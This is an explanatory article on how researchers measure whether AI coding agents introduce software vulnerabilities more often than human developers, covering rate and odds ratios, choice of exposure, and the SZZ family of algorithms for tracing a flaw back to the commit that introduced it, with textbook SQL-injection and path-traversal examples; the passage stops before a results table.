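# Measuring whether AI coding agents introduce vulnerabilities more often than human developers

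## What is being compared and how the measurement works

Coding agents are AI systems that edit a software repository, run tools in it and submit the changes, with or without a person directing them. They are now common in programming. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used a coding agent every day at work, and Google's report that agents generate 75% of the company's new code.

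Both people and agents write insecure code, so measuring whether agents introduce vulnerabilities more often means comparing two rates. Published comparisons can point in opposite directions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-chat* that code written almost entirely by agents introduces about 3.8 times as many security problems per line as code written by people. Kraishan (2026) finds in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that a bundle of changes from an agent is less likely than one from a person to contain any security problem (2.9% against 4.6%). Both results can be true because the studies use different units and cover different agents and months. Both studies also count warnings from code-analysis tools, which may not be real vulnerabilities.

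### One flaw from start to finish

A repository is a project's files together with their history, which most projects keep in a program called Git. The history is made up of commits, each of which records one change with an author, a date and a message. GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) explains that a commit is not stored as a change, but as a snapshot of the whole project plus a pointer to the previous commit. Git compares the two snapshots to work out the diff, the list of removed and added lines.

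Imagine a small web shop with a handler, a piece of code that answers one kind of request. In January commit A creates the handler, which lists the items belonging to whoever has logged in. In March commit B adds a search box, and the new code builds its database query by gluing the visitor's text into the middle of a command:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND name = '" + name + "'"
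rows = db.execute(query)
```

This works for anyone who types "lamp". But a visitor who types `x' OR 'a'='a` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every item of every owner. The flaw is an SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database queries. It is number 89 in the CWE, the standard catalogue of types of security weakness, and MITRE's *CWE-89* walks through nearly the same attack. In September somebody notices, and commit C repairs the handler by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Its diff looks like this:

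```
- query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user + "' AND name = '" + name + "'"
- rows = db.execute(query)
+ query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?"
+ rows = db.execute(query, (user, name))
```

B is the vulnerability-introducing commit and C is the fixing commit. If the shop's software is public, the flaw may also get a CVE, a numbered public record of one known vulnerability. A CWE number is instead assigned to the kind of mistake that the vulnerability is an instance of.

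Going from C back to B is called tracing. The basic tool for it is `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. According to the Git manual, the output covers only lines still in the file, so a researcher has to run the command on the snapshot just before C, which still contains the faulty lines. There, it shows B as the last commit to change them. If someone had renamed a variable on the query line in June, it would have shown the harmless June commit instead.

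Commits usually reach a project in groups, such as pull requests. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge the changes on one branch of a repository into another. Colleagues comment on the diff line by line, automated checks run, and someone decides whether to merge the changes. Commit B may have gone through this process. If so, a study that counts pull requests would record one vulnerable pull request, regardless of how many commits it contained.

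### Who, or what, wrote commit B

"Written by AI" covers quite different ways of working. With autocomplete, a model suggests the next line or few lines while a person types, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Most studies of AI code security before 2025 examined this kind of tool or models answering single prompts. With a steered agent, the person describes the change they want, the agent reads the repository and edits the files, and the person corrects it over several rounds. An unattended agent takes the written request, makes the change, runs the tests and opens the pull request itself. A human may not look at the code until review, or may never look at it.

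Even when developers steer the agent, the share of code that each writes varies widely. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to log their work with agents, with a record of who wrote each committed line. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which they call vibe coding. In another 33.9% both contributed. In the remaining 25.0% the human wrote every line but still had an agent at hand to explain code, debug or handle Git, so the study's "human-only" group also had AI help. The vibe coders also took an active part. Across all ways of working, users interrupted or pushed back on about half of their turns with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

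Authorship is even harder to determine in pull requests, since a person can add commits to one that an agent opened. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined merged pull requests opened by agents and found that, excluding OpenAI's Codex, agents had written an average of 78.8% of the commits in each one. Only 54.1% of them contained only agent commits. If commit B is in such a pull request, the label on the pull request does not show who wrote the query.

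### A vulnerability, a finding and a bug

CVE records use the definition in *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. In the shop, an attacker reads other people's items (confidentiality) and might also alter them (integrity) or bring the site down (availability).

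Coding errors that create vulnerabilities are bugs, but most bugs are not vulnerabilities. For example, a handler that sorts items by price instead of by name has a bug that an attacker can't exploit. A group of developers, human or AI, could therefore introduce few bugs but many vulnerabilities, or the reverse. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests contained bug-introducing commits about as often as human ones, or slightly less often. This finding would be evidence about security only if groups that introduce more bugs also introduce more vulnerabilities, which would have to be shown separately.

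A scanner finding is a warning from a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns. A decent scanner would flag the query in commit B. It might also flag the same line in a program where the line is harmless because `name` can only come from a fixed list. It would probably miss a handler that doesn't check who owns an item, because that code contains no suspicious pattern. A small error in a pattern can greatly distort a count. An early version of Kraishan's detector for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it.

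The strongest evidence of a vulnerability is an attack that works. Sun and colleagues ran prepared exploits, such as an injection that makes the database leak records, against the web applications their agents had built. A successful exploit confirms the vulnerability, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a different input might have succeeded. Counts made this way are therefore minimums. Outside the laboratory, a project's maintainers usually confirm a vulnerability by acknowledging it, often with a CVE.

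Papers use these terms inconsistently. Baumann and colleagues use the word "vulnerabilities" for findings from Semgrep, a scanner. Kraishan calls nearly the same thing a "smell" and states that pattern matching cannot confirm that it is exploitable.

### The chain of measurement

To compare agents with people, a researcher has to summarize flaws like the one in the shop as a single number. The full process has six steps.

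| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Discover flaws | Security advisories, CVE records, bug reports, scans or exploits | A list of flaws, where possible with the fixing commit of each |
| Trace them | Each fixing commit and the repository's history | The vulnerability-introducing commit |
| Label authorship | Every commit in the sample, harmless ones included | "Agent", "human" or "unknown" for each |
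| Choose the exposure | The labelled commits | The amount of work each group did, in commits, lines or some other unit |
| Adjust for differences | Counts, exposures, and facts such as project, language, date and task | Rates for agents and humans doing similar work |
| Compare | The adjusted rates | A ratio, with a margin of uncertainty |

A vulnerability can be traced to its origin only if someone has found it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification* that maintainers patch many vulnerabilities silently and that most of these never enter a public database. Tracing by hand is slow. For their set of 1,128 vulnerabilities, two experienced annotators worked independently, a third settled disagreements, and each vulnerability took about half a person-hour. Large studies use algorithms instead, mostly from a family called SZZ that builds on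 `git blame`.

Researchers label commits as agent-written using traces that agents leave. For example, Claude Code adds a line to its commit messages naming Claude as co-author, which *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used to collect 7.8 million commits. Weaker evidence is not enough. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which starts from security advisories and follows them to the commits they cite, does not treat a project's adoption of an agent as proof that the agent wrote a given change. The same labelling rule has to apply to harmless and vulnerable commits, or the numerator and denominator of the vulnerability rate will describe different groups.

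Kraishan's design is a simple example of adjustment. It includes human pull requests only from the 810 repositories that also had agent ones, and only from the same months. This removes differences between projects that use agents and projects that don't, but people may still give agents different jobs from the ones they keep within a project.

Baumann and colleagues scanned the modified files before and after each commit and counted the new findings, so they did not need to trace vulnerabilities back to their origins or wait for fixes. However, a scanner finding is not necessarily a vulnerability. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* traced fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, but it covered ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

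### Rates and ratios

A rate is a count divided by an exposure, the amount of work in which the counted events could have happened:

rate = vulnerabilities introduced / exposure

The rate ratio divides one rate by the other:

rate ratio = (agent vulnerabilities / agent exposure) / (human vulnerabilities / human exposure)

Above 1, agents introduce more for the same exposure, and below 1 they introduce fewer.

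Many papers report an odds ratio, which suits yes-or-no data such as "this pull request contains at least one finding". If p is the share of pull requests for which the answer is yes, the odds are p / (1 − p), and

odds ratio = [p_agent / (1 − p_agent)] / [p_human / (1 − p_human)]

Kraishan's 2.9% and 4.6% correspond to a reported odds ratio of 0.63. Dividing the two percentages gives nearly the same figure because both are small. When vulnerabilities are common, the odds ratio and the ratio of percentages differ more. If 60% of agents' solutions to a test were vulnerable and 40% of people's were, agents would be 1.5 times as likely to produce a vulnerable solution, but the odds ratio would be 2.25. Reading that as "2.25 times as likely" is a mistake that is easy to make with laboratory results, where failures are often common.

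A hazard ratio brings in time. Take all commits of age t in which nobody has yet reported a vulnerability. The hazard is the share of them that receive a report in the next short interval, divided by the length of that interval:

hazard ratio = agent hazard at age t / human hazard at age t

Survival analysis can handle censoring, which occurs when observation ends before an event has happened. A commit from last month with no known flaw counts only as one month without a reported flaw. But a hazard ratio of 2 for reports of flaws in agent code, compared with human code, could mean that agent code has twice as many flaws or that people find its flaws sooner.

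*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports an "SZZ ratio" of 0.33 for Claude Code, which compares an observed share with an expected one, for bugs rather than vulnerabilities. It is not a rate ratio, though it looks like one. The paper takes human commits whose messages suggest a bug fix, finds how often the previous commit to the same file came from the agent, and divides that share by the agent's share of all commits in the project. Even with perfect data, the result would differ from a rate ratio. If agents make half of a project's commits and introduce 9 of its 14 vulnerabilities, observed over expected is 64% / 50%, or about 1.3, while the rate ratio per commit is 9 / 5, or 1.8.

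### What to divide by

Let those 14 vulnerabilities come from the following (invented) project.

| | Commits | Lines | Vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 commits | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 |
| Agents | 1,000 | 150,000 | 9 | 9 | 0.06 |
| Rate ratio | | | | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Agents are 1.8 times as bad per commit and 0.6 times as bad per line. There is no error in the arithmetic. The agents' commits are three times as long, and 1.8 divided by 3 is 0.6. (Chance could also account for a good deal here. With counts of 9 and 5, an approximate 95% interval around the 1.8 runs from 0.6 to 5.4.)

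The per-commit figure measures how likely a commit is to introduce a flaw, which matters to a maintainer reviewing a single commit. By these counts, a commit is more likely to introduce a flaw if an agent wrote it. The per-line figure measures how many flaws a given amount of code contains, which matters to someone deciding which code to read in a fixed number of hours.

Neither number quite measures what most people want to know, which is whether the agent does the same job less safely. If agents need 150 lines for a feature that a person writes in 50, dividing by lines makes the agents look safer just for writing longer code, and 1.8 is the fairer number. If each agent commit delivers three features and each human commit delivers one, 0.6 is fairer. The ideal denominator would be the amount of working functionality, but repositories don't record that.

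Real data also give different results per pull request and per line. In Kraishan's sample, 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests contained at least one smell, about twice the human share. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the median human one, and the difference in smells per line was negligible.

Total harm also depends on the volume of code, which no ratio measures. Suppose the convenience of agents leads the invented project to merge 5,000 agent commits instead of 1,000. At the same rates, agents would introduce 45 vulnerabilities, nine times the 5 from human developers, while the rate ratio per line would still be 0.6. Repairs offset some of the harm. Baumann and colleagues found that vibe-coded commits removed 0.08 findings per 1,000 lines added, compared with 0.04 for human-only commits, but introduced 0.47, compared with 0.12. The net increase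 was 0.39 findings per 1,000 lines for vibe-coded commits and 0.08 for human-only commits.

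## Tracing a vulnerability back to the commit that introduced it

To trace a vulnerability with `git blame`, someone has to choose which lines to look up and decide which of the resulting commits introduced it. The SZZ algorithms use rules to make both choices.

### The 2005 algorithm

Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller described the original five-step algorithm in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (2005), and later researchers named it SZZ after their initials. The three wrote it for ordinary bugs and for CVS, a version control system that predates Git. The `annotate` command in CVS does the same job as `git blame`.

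1. Find the fixing commit. The original method searches commit messages for bug numbers and for words such as "fixed", then checks each number against the project's bug database. Without the check, a message like "Updated copyrights to 2004" could pass for a repair of bug 2004.
2. List the lines that the fixing commit deleted or changed. A diff shows a changed line as a deletion plus an addition, so these are the lines marked with a minus.
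3. Run blame on those lines in the snapshot just before the fix. Each line yields one candidate commit.
4. Discard candidates that cannot have caused the bug because they are newer than the bug report.
5. Return the remaining candidates.

In pseudocode:

```
function SZZ(fix, report_date):
    before = the snapshot just before fix
    candidates = empty set
    for each line that fix deleted or changed:
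        add blame(before, line) to candidates
    remove every commit dated after report_date
    return candidates
```

For the web shop's fixing commit C, both deleted lines lead to B, so SZZ returns only B. In the 2005 paper's example of the date test, someone reports a bug on 3 April 2003, and the later fix changes three lines that date from commits of 12 February, 23 May and 10 June. Only the February commit existed when the bug was reported, so only that one passes the date test. The pseudocode leaves out two exceptions. The full algorithm keeps a commit made after the bug report if that commit was itself a fix, since it may have been a failed first attempt at the same bug, or if it is also a valid candidate for another bug.

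The first step is often easier for vulnerabilities because security advisories and CVE records frequently link to the fixing commit. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that they typically do not name the commit that introduced the vulnerability. The difficulty is in steps two and three, which assume that the lines a fix removes are the faulty ones and that the last commit to touch them made them faulty.

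### What the variants change

The second assumption can fail for trivial reasons. In *Automatic Identification of Bug-Introducing Changes*, Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2006) give the example of a function that tests whether a report is missing when it should test whether the report is present. The first revision contains the mistake. The second only renames the function and moves a bracket from the end of the faulty line to its own line. The third fixes the test, rewords a comment and deletes a blank line. The original SZZ looks up all three lines edited in the third revision, although the comment and blank line cannot contain a bug. It traces the faulty line to the second revision instead of the first, because moving the bracket counts as a change.

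The AG-SZZ variant ignores comments, blank lines and formatting. It also replaces the simple blame output with an annotation graph, in which every line of every revision is a node linked to the lines it developed from. Following these links backwards gives a line's position in each older revision, and therefore the function it belonged to before any renaming. In the example, AG-SZZ skips the moved bracket and reaches the first revision.

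Later variants of SZZ mostly skip more kinds of changes or pick one commit from the candidates. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues describe the main ones in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of SZZ Variants Through a Developer-informed Oracle*.

| Variant | Builds on | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| B-SZZ | | The original algorithm |
| AG-SZZ | B-SZZ | Uses an annotation graph and ignores comments, blank lines and formatting |
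| DJ-SZZ | AG-SZZ | Also ignores lines that do not execute, such as imports, and maps line numbers between revisions in another way |
| MA-SZZ | AG-SZZ | Also skips commits that only merge branches, copy them or alter file properties |
| RA-SZZ | MA-SZZ | Also skips refactoring, meaning changes to names or structure that leave behaviour alone (Java only) |
| L-SZZ | AG-SZZ | Returns only the candidate that changed the most lines |
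| R-SZZ | AG-SZZ | Returns only the latest candidate |

L-SZZ and R-SZZ are convenient for studies that need one introducing commit per flaw, but a commit's size or date doesn't show that it caused the flaw. VCCFinder, a tool built for vulnerabilities, instead picks the commit to which blame assigns the most lines, according to *A Vulnerability Introducing Commit Dataset for Java* by Aladics, Hegedűs and Ferenc.

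Reverts cause a similar error to the moved bracket. When a developer undoes an earlier commit, blame attributes the restored lines to the revert rather than to the commit that first added them. Rosa and colleagues added a rule that recognises reverts by their messages and drops them from the candidates, but it does not find the commit that introduced the vulnerability.

### Why the last commit is often the wrong one

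Suppose the web shop also lets customers download invoices. Four commits write the line that builds the path to the file:

```
1  January     path = "invoices/" + name
2  March       path = "data/invoices/" + name
3  June        path = "data/invoices/" + filename
4  September   path = "data/invoices/" + filename.split("/")[-1]
```

Commit 1 creates the download handler. Commit 2 moves the invoices to another folder, and commit 3 renames a variable. In September somebody notices that a visitor can request `../../settings.ini` and receive the shop's settings, because `..` means "the folder above". Commit 4 fixes this by keeping only the part of the name after the last slash.

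B-SZZ runs blame on the line that commit 4 replaced and returns commit 3. This is wrong because the renaming in commit 3 didn't make the code less safe. A variant that recognises refactoring would skip commit 3 and return commit 2, which is also wrong. Commit 2 moved the folder, which changed the program's behaviour, so no filter for cosmetic changes or refactoring would exclude it.

Trying the attack on each snapshot shows which commit introduced the vulnerability. The attack works after commits 3 and 2. It also works after commit 1, where the invoices are one folder higher and the visitor needs one fewer `../`. There was no handler to attack before commit 1, so that commit introduced the vulnerability, and the two later developers (or agents) edited a line that was already unsafe.

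Vulnerabilities often appear to have been introduced before the last commit that changed the vulnerable line. Users soon notice a bug that breaks a feature, but a missing protection can go unnoticed until an attacker looks for it, so the line may be edited many times before the flaw is found. In *V-SZZ*, Bao, Xia and colleagues traced 172 CVEs by hand in 5 C/C++ and 41 Java projects. For 92 of the 188 fixing commits, more than one earlier commit had changed the repaired lines, and in 88 of those cases the flaw was introduced before the most recent of them. They call such flaws foundational, meaning present from the initial version, and cite Ozment and Schechter's study of the OpenBSD operating system, in which more than half of vulnerabilities were foundational.

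One of their cases, CVE-2015-1830 in the message server ActiveMQ, closely resembles the invoice example. It also let attackers escape from a folder. The last commit before the fix had added code to strip slashes from the file name, and the one before that had only changed formatting. The unsafe line was older than both. Treating the last commit as the source of the vulnerability would have implied that no released version was vulnerable, although the CVE record covers every 5.x version before 5.11.2.

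### V-SZZ

Bao and colleagues published V-SZZ in 2022 in response to this. Like the other variants, it starts by running blame on the lines that the fix deleted or changed, ignoring comments, blank lines and formatting. If the commit it finds replaced an older version of the line, V-SZZ runs blame again on that version. It repeats this until it reaches a commit that added the line or the whole file, or the start of the repository. It returns the earliest commit found for each line, so a fix that touches several lines can still produce several commits.

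Recognising an older version of a line is the hard part. For Java, V-SZZ compares syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure. For C and C++, it compares the text and position of lines, and accepts a match if their similarity is at least 0.75. Similarity is based on edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one line into the other.

The text method can be applied to the invoice line. Take similarity to be one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer line. Going back from commit 3 to commit 2 removes the four letters of "file" from a line of 34 characters, for a similarity of 0.88. From commit 2 to commit 1, five characters disappear out of 30, which gives 0.83. Both values pass, and V-SZZ returns commit 1, the right answer. Now suppose that commit 3 had instead rewritten the line like this:

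```
path = os.path.join(INVOICE_DIR, filename)
```

The attack would still work, but the similarity to the old line would be at most 0.71. V-SZZ would treat the line as new and return commit 3.

Such failures occur in real projects. In one Linux vulnerability, the text comparison matched a line to an identical line deleted from a different function. In a flaw in Apache CXF, a Java library, the syntax-tree comparison didn't match `parser.parse(is)` to the longer expression it had replaced, so it missed the commit that introduced the flaw.

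Bao and colleagues compared V-SZZ with older variants of SZZ on CVEs they had traced by hand. Recall is the share of true introducing commits that an algorithm finds, precision is the share of the commits it flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Projects | Algorithm | True commit found | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/C++ | B-SZZ | 63 of 100 | 0.676 | 0.568 | 0.617 |
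| | AG-SZZ | 67 of 100 | 0.730 | 0.509 | 0.600 |
| | V-SZZ | 86 of 100 | 0.851 | 0.649 | 0.736 |
| Java | B-SZZ | 47 of 72 | 0.687 | 0.359 | 0.472 |
| | AG-SZZ | 51 of 72 | 0.731 | 0.521 | 0.608 |
| | V-SZZ | 59 of 72 | 0.836 | 0.505 | 0.630 |

The gain from V-SZZ is large for C and C++ but small for Java, where AG-SZZ is slightly more precise. Even where V-SZZ performs best, about a third of the commits it returns are wrong.

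The test also favoured V-SZZ in two ways. First, it covered only fixes that deleted one to five lines, which leave little room for irrelevant edits. Second, when the lines of one fix led to several introducing commits, the annotators counted the earliest as the true one because they assumed older code was more likely to be the source, and V-SZZ is based on the same assumption. They had no working attacks to run, so they judged whether each snapshot was vulnerable from the code and the CVE description. Qi and colleagues measured much lower scores for V-SZZ on a newer set of CVEs with no limit on the size of the fix.

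Bao and colleagues built V-SZZ to identify which released versions a CVE affects, and its F1 on that task is far higher, at 0.928 for C/C++ and 0.952 for Java. Those scores are of little use for judging how often it finds the right author. A wrong commit often falls between the same two releases as the right one, so it gives the correct list of versions even though it may have a different author.

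Going back to the first commit is not a better rule for flaws in general. On 79 ordinary Java bugs, V-SZZ found the introducing commit for 29 and B-SZZ for 53. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) studied ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel, whose developers note in a fix which commit it repairs. In 3,115 of the fixes where B-SZZ failed, the introducing commit was further back in the history of a repaired line. The introducing commit was the oldest in 1,489 of these histories, the second newest in 1,272 and somewhere in between in 354.

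Some vulnerabilities also come from the last commit to change the faulty line. CVE-2018-14884, in the programming language PHP, concerns code that recognises the "Content-Length:" header in a web server's reply. The line originally compared the right number of characters, hard-coded as 16. A later commit replaced that number with a calculated length but left the colon out of the calculation, which could crash the program. V-SZZ traces the vulnerability past that commit to older, correct code.

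### Fixes that only add lines

Every method so far starts from a line that the fix removed or replaced. Many security fixes do neither, because the flaw is something missing. Suppose the shop shows an item to anyone who knows its number, and the fix adds a check on who owns it:

```
  item = db.get(item_id)
+ if item.owner != user:
+     return forbidden()
  return show(item)
```

When a fix only adds lines, SZZ returns no commit, because the added lines have no earlier history and there are no removed lines to trace. Bao and colleagues excluded such fixes, which made up 25.5% of 4,037 vulnerability-fixing commits in C/C++ projects and 13.4% of 1,282 in Java projects. Qi and colleagues found 87 among 557 fixes (16%) for recent CVEs in C and C++ code. The share for ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel is similar, at 17.5% in Lyu and colleagues' data.

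A study can leave these flaws out, but that biases its sample against one kind of vulnerability, the forgotten check. Alternatively, it can trace some other line. The A-SZZ variant traces every line in the block of code around the addition. Rosa and colleagues trace lines that define or use the same variables as the added ones. Bao and colleagues suggest the commit that created the file, since flaws of this kind are usually foundational. In the shop example, that commit would be wrong if the file already held other handlers when somebody added this one, because the commit would be older than the vulnerable code.

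D-SZZ, Qi and colleagues' algorithm, uses a more specific heuristic. They derived seven repair patterns from 125 security fixes, including adding a check, correcting a value and enlarging a buffer. D-SZZ identifies the pattern and extracts the variables that the fix protects, here `item` and `user`. It finds a mention of such a variable before the added code, searches forward from there in the unfixed code for the next statement that uses the variable, and traces that statement back as V-SZZ would. For `item`, this leads to `return show(item)`, which exposes the data. D-SZZ searches only within a single function, so when the unsafe use is elsewhere, it traces an earlier mention of the variable instead.

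When a commit introduces a flaw by deleting a check, git blame cannot find that commit, because none of its lines remain in the code. Such commits are rare among ordinary bugs, making up 0.7% of the introducing commits in Lyu and colleagues' kernel data. They may be more common among vulnerabilities, since removing a check is an obvious way to create one.

*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested these situations directly on small artificial histories with known answers. It ran four SZZ tools in nine configurations, including B-SZZ, AG-SZZ, MA-SZZ, L-SZZ and R-SZZ. No configuration passed any of the 17 histories involving omitted or deleted code, and none returned a commit in the 14 where the fix only added lines. These results don't measure how often the problem arises in practice, but the failure follows from the design of the tools.

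### Mixed fixes and shared causes

A commit that fixes a vulnerability often contains other changes. A developer who repairs a vulnerable line may also tidy a nearby function, and SZZ will trace the tidied lines as if they had been vulnerable too. V-SZZ, which follows lines back to their origin, has the same problem because it also traces the irrelevant lines. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) describes a bug fix in a repository called snake that added two lines and deleted two. The deleted lines were unrelated to the bug, but they were the only ones SZZ could trace.

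The deleted line can also be relevant without being the faulty one. Qi and colleagues describe a memory overflow in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The fix added a condition to an existing `if` statement to reject lengths that were too small. The diff shows this change as a deleted `if` line and an added one, so SZZ traces the deleted line. The old check was correct but incomplete, and the dangerous code was a later statement that used the unchecked length.

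Larger fixes create more opportunities for such errors. Nearly half of the 557 recent fixes that Qi and colleagues collected changed more than five lines. A single fix may also repair two flaws with different origins.

CVE-2016-3674, a flaw in the Java library XStream, combines several of these problems. The library read XML files without turning off a feature that lets a file pull in outside content. Fixing it meant setting the same missing option in about seven files. Aladics and colleagues ran an SZZ tool on the fix and got 17 candidate commits, many of which had only changed comments, neighbouring lines or configuration files. They then ranked the candidates by how closely the files in each resembled the files just before the fix. Of the two highest-ranked commits, one had created a vulnerable file and added the unsafe method to a second, and the other had made smaller changes to several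 of the affected files.

In XStream, several commits arguably introduced the vulnerability, each in its own file. Two commits can also combine to produce a single faulty line. In one of Higo and colleagues' histories, one commit adds half of a wrong condition and a second adds the other half. Line-by-line blame returns only the second commit, while a version of the tool that runs blame on each word and symbol separately returns both. But that version finds nothing to trace when a fix only adds a symbol, as when `return locked;` becomes `return !locked;`, even though line-by-line blame would have a changed line to trace.

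This comes from a difference in definitions. Higo and colleagues require a correct answer to include every commit that the failure depended on. Bao and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, count only the earliest introducing commit for each vulnerability. If a person wrote the first half of a condition and an agent wrote the second, both would be held responsible under Higo and colleagues' definition, but only one would be under the other.

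### Flaws created by a change somewhere else

Code can become vulnerable without anyone editing it, and the commit that tracing identifies then depends on where the maintainers fix the flaw. Suppose an online shop has a function `export(path)` that sends a file, and only a nightly script calls it, with fixed paths. A year later, somebody adds a web page that passes a visitor's text to the function, so an attacker can now read any file on the server. The function's author wrote code that was safe in its setting, and the page's author may never have looked inside it. If the maintainers add a check by changing the function's existing lines, tracing leads to the function's author. If they fix the call on the web page, tracing leads to the page's author.

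Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, found four cases among 79 ordinary Java bugs in which an earlier commit contained a hidden fault and a later one triggered it by changing how the program used the code. Their tests passed before the later commit and failed after it, which supports naming the later commit, but the faulty code came from the earlier one. They judged that evidence supported both answers and dropped the cases from their corrected dataset. If the bug were a vulnerability, trying an attack on each snapshot would likewise point to the later commit, because the code wasn't exploitable before it.

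The introducing commit and its fix may not share a file. Lyu and colleagues describe a kernel commit that changed a constant used in several files, each of which then needed a unit conversion. The developer missed one file, and the later fix changed only that file. The lines it fixed were correct until the constant changed, so the introducing commit doesn't appear in their history. In the kernel data, more than 13% of introducing commits have no file in common with their fix.

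Sometimes no commit is responsible. According to an abstract reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *Reproducibility and Credibility in Empirical Software Engineering* (2021), the belief that the repaired lines introduced the bug covers "just one case", and some bugs arise regardless of the project's own code. A change in an outside library's behaviour can cause such a bug. A tool that traces deleted lines will still return a commit if the fix deleted any, even though the correct answer is "none". Newer tracers built on language models, such as *MAS-SZZ* (2026), try to work out the cause from the CVE description before choosing what to trace.

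### Copied commits and squashed pull requests

Maintainers who support several versions of a program often copy a commit from one branch to another, and each copy gets its own identifier. Bao and colleagues found copied fixes for 85 of the 172 vulnerabilities they studied and copied vulnerability-introducing commits for 19. A researcher who does not match the copies may count one mistake several times, or mark a correct answer as wrong because it refers to a copy on another branch. V-SZZ finds copies by comparing fingerprints of the changed code.

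Squashing a pull request combines its commits into one new commit and puts only that on the main branch, whereas an ordinary merge keeps them all (Petrulio, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022, *SZZ in the Time of Pull Requests*). Suppose an agent opened a pull request with three commits, a person added a fourth containing the vulnerable query, and the maintainer squashed them. Blame will correctly identify the squashed commit, but the main branch no longer shows which of the four original commits the query came from.

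The hosting site may still hold the original commits. Petrulio and colleagues queried GitHub to connect introducing and fixing commits to their pull requests, and traced flaws between whole pull requests. Their starting dataset had 1,930 links between a fix and its cause. They discarded 1,680 because at least one of the two commits did not belong to a pull request, and 145 remained after other exclusions. When the original commits are unavailable, a study can identify which pull request introduced a vulnerability but not who wrote the vulnerable line, and it must also measure exposure in pull requests.

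## How accurate the tracing methods are

Researchers score a tracer by running it on flaws whose introducing commits they already know and counting how often it returns those commits. The score therefore depends on how the known commits were identified.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers can manually trace each vulnerability to the commit that introduced it. Hinrichs, Iannone and colleagues (2024) did this in *Back to the Roots* for 100 Java vulnerabilities drawn at random from a public collection. For each one, a security-trained researcher read the CVE record and the fix, then marked the lines that made the code vulnerable, whether or not the fix had changed them. The researcher ran `git blame` on those lines, repeatedly if necessary, until it was clear which commit had introduced the flaw. The work took 250 hours. A second researcher repeated 30 of the cases and reached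 a different answer in one.

The people who assign these labels did not write the code, and they do not always agree. Chen and colleagues' two annotators initially disagreed on 134 of 1,128 vulnerabilities, or about one in eight. Sometimes the real introducing commit isn't in the repository. In 9 of Hinrichs and colleagues' 100 cases, the commit identified as the source was the project's first, which had imported all the code from an older version control system.

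Developers know their own code well, and some of them write down which commit caused a bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* searched 19.6 million GitHub commits for messages like "fix bug in comparator introduced by e58f75d", where "e58f75d" identifies the commit that introduced the bug. It used grammatical rules to narrow these to 3,585 messages and kept 1,930 after reading them by hand. Linux kernel developers routinely record the same information in a line that begins with "Fixes:".

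These notes cover bugs in general, not just vulnerabilities. They are also rare outside the kernel, and developers may write them mostly when the cause was easy to find. If a developer used `git blame` to find the commit that introduced the bug, the note may repeat a mistake made by `git blame`. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, examined 13 kernel fixes where their tracer disagreed with the developer's note, and judged the note questionable in 3.

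Many studies reuse a curated set of CVEs that others have labelled, which saves work but also carries over the choices made in building the set. Bao and colleagues, who built V-SZZ, kept only fixes that deleted one to five lines. When labelling, they looked up only the deleted lines, which are the same lines SZZ starts from. Chen and colleagues' set has no such limit, but 717 of its 1,128 vulnerabilities come from the Linux kernel.

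### What a score counts

Most evaluations report precision (the share of returned commits that are correct), recall (the share of true introducing commits found) and their harmonic mean, F1. Some evaluations pool the commits from all fixes before calculating these scores, while others calculate the scores for each fix and average them. For example, if a tracer returns one commit for one fix, which is correct, and nine for another, of which one is correct, precision is 20% with pooling and 56% with averaging.

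Studies also count different things. Suppose a file has 13 commits. Commit 3 introduces a flaw and commit 13 fixes it, so the versions of the file from commits 3 to 12 are vulnerable. The project publishes a release after each of commits 2, 5, 8 and 11. A tracer wrongly returns commit 4 as the one that introduced the flaw.

| What the study counts | Score for this answer |
|---|---|
| Introducing commits | Precision 0%, recall 0% |
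| Vulnerable versions of the file | Precision 100%, recall 90% (9 of 10 found) |
| Vulnerabilities with every affected release identified | Correct |

A study of who introduces vulnerabilities needs the right commit, so only the first kind of score measures what it needs.

### Scores for the older tracers

Hinrichs and colleagues ran 12 variants of SZZ on 70 of Bao and colleagues' Java vulnerabilities and on their own sample of 100. The table gives pooled scores for five of the variants. RS-SZZ, from Aladics and colleagues, ranks the candidates and here returns only the top one. VF-SZZ, the search rule from VCCFinder, also runs blame on the lines around added code.

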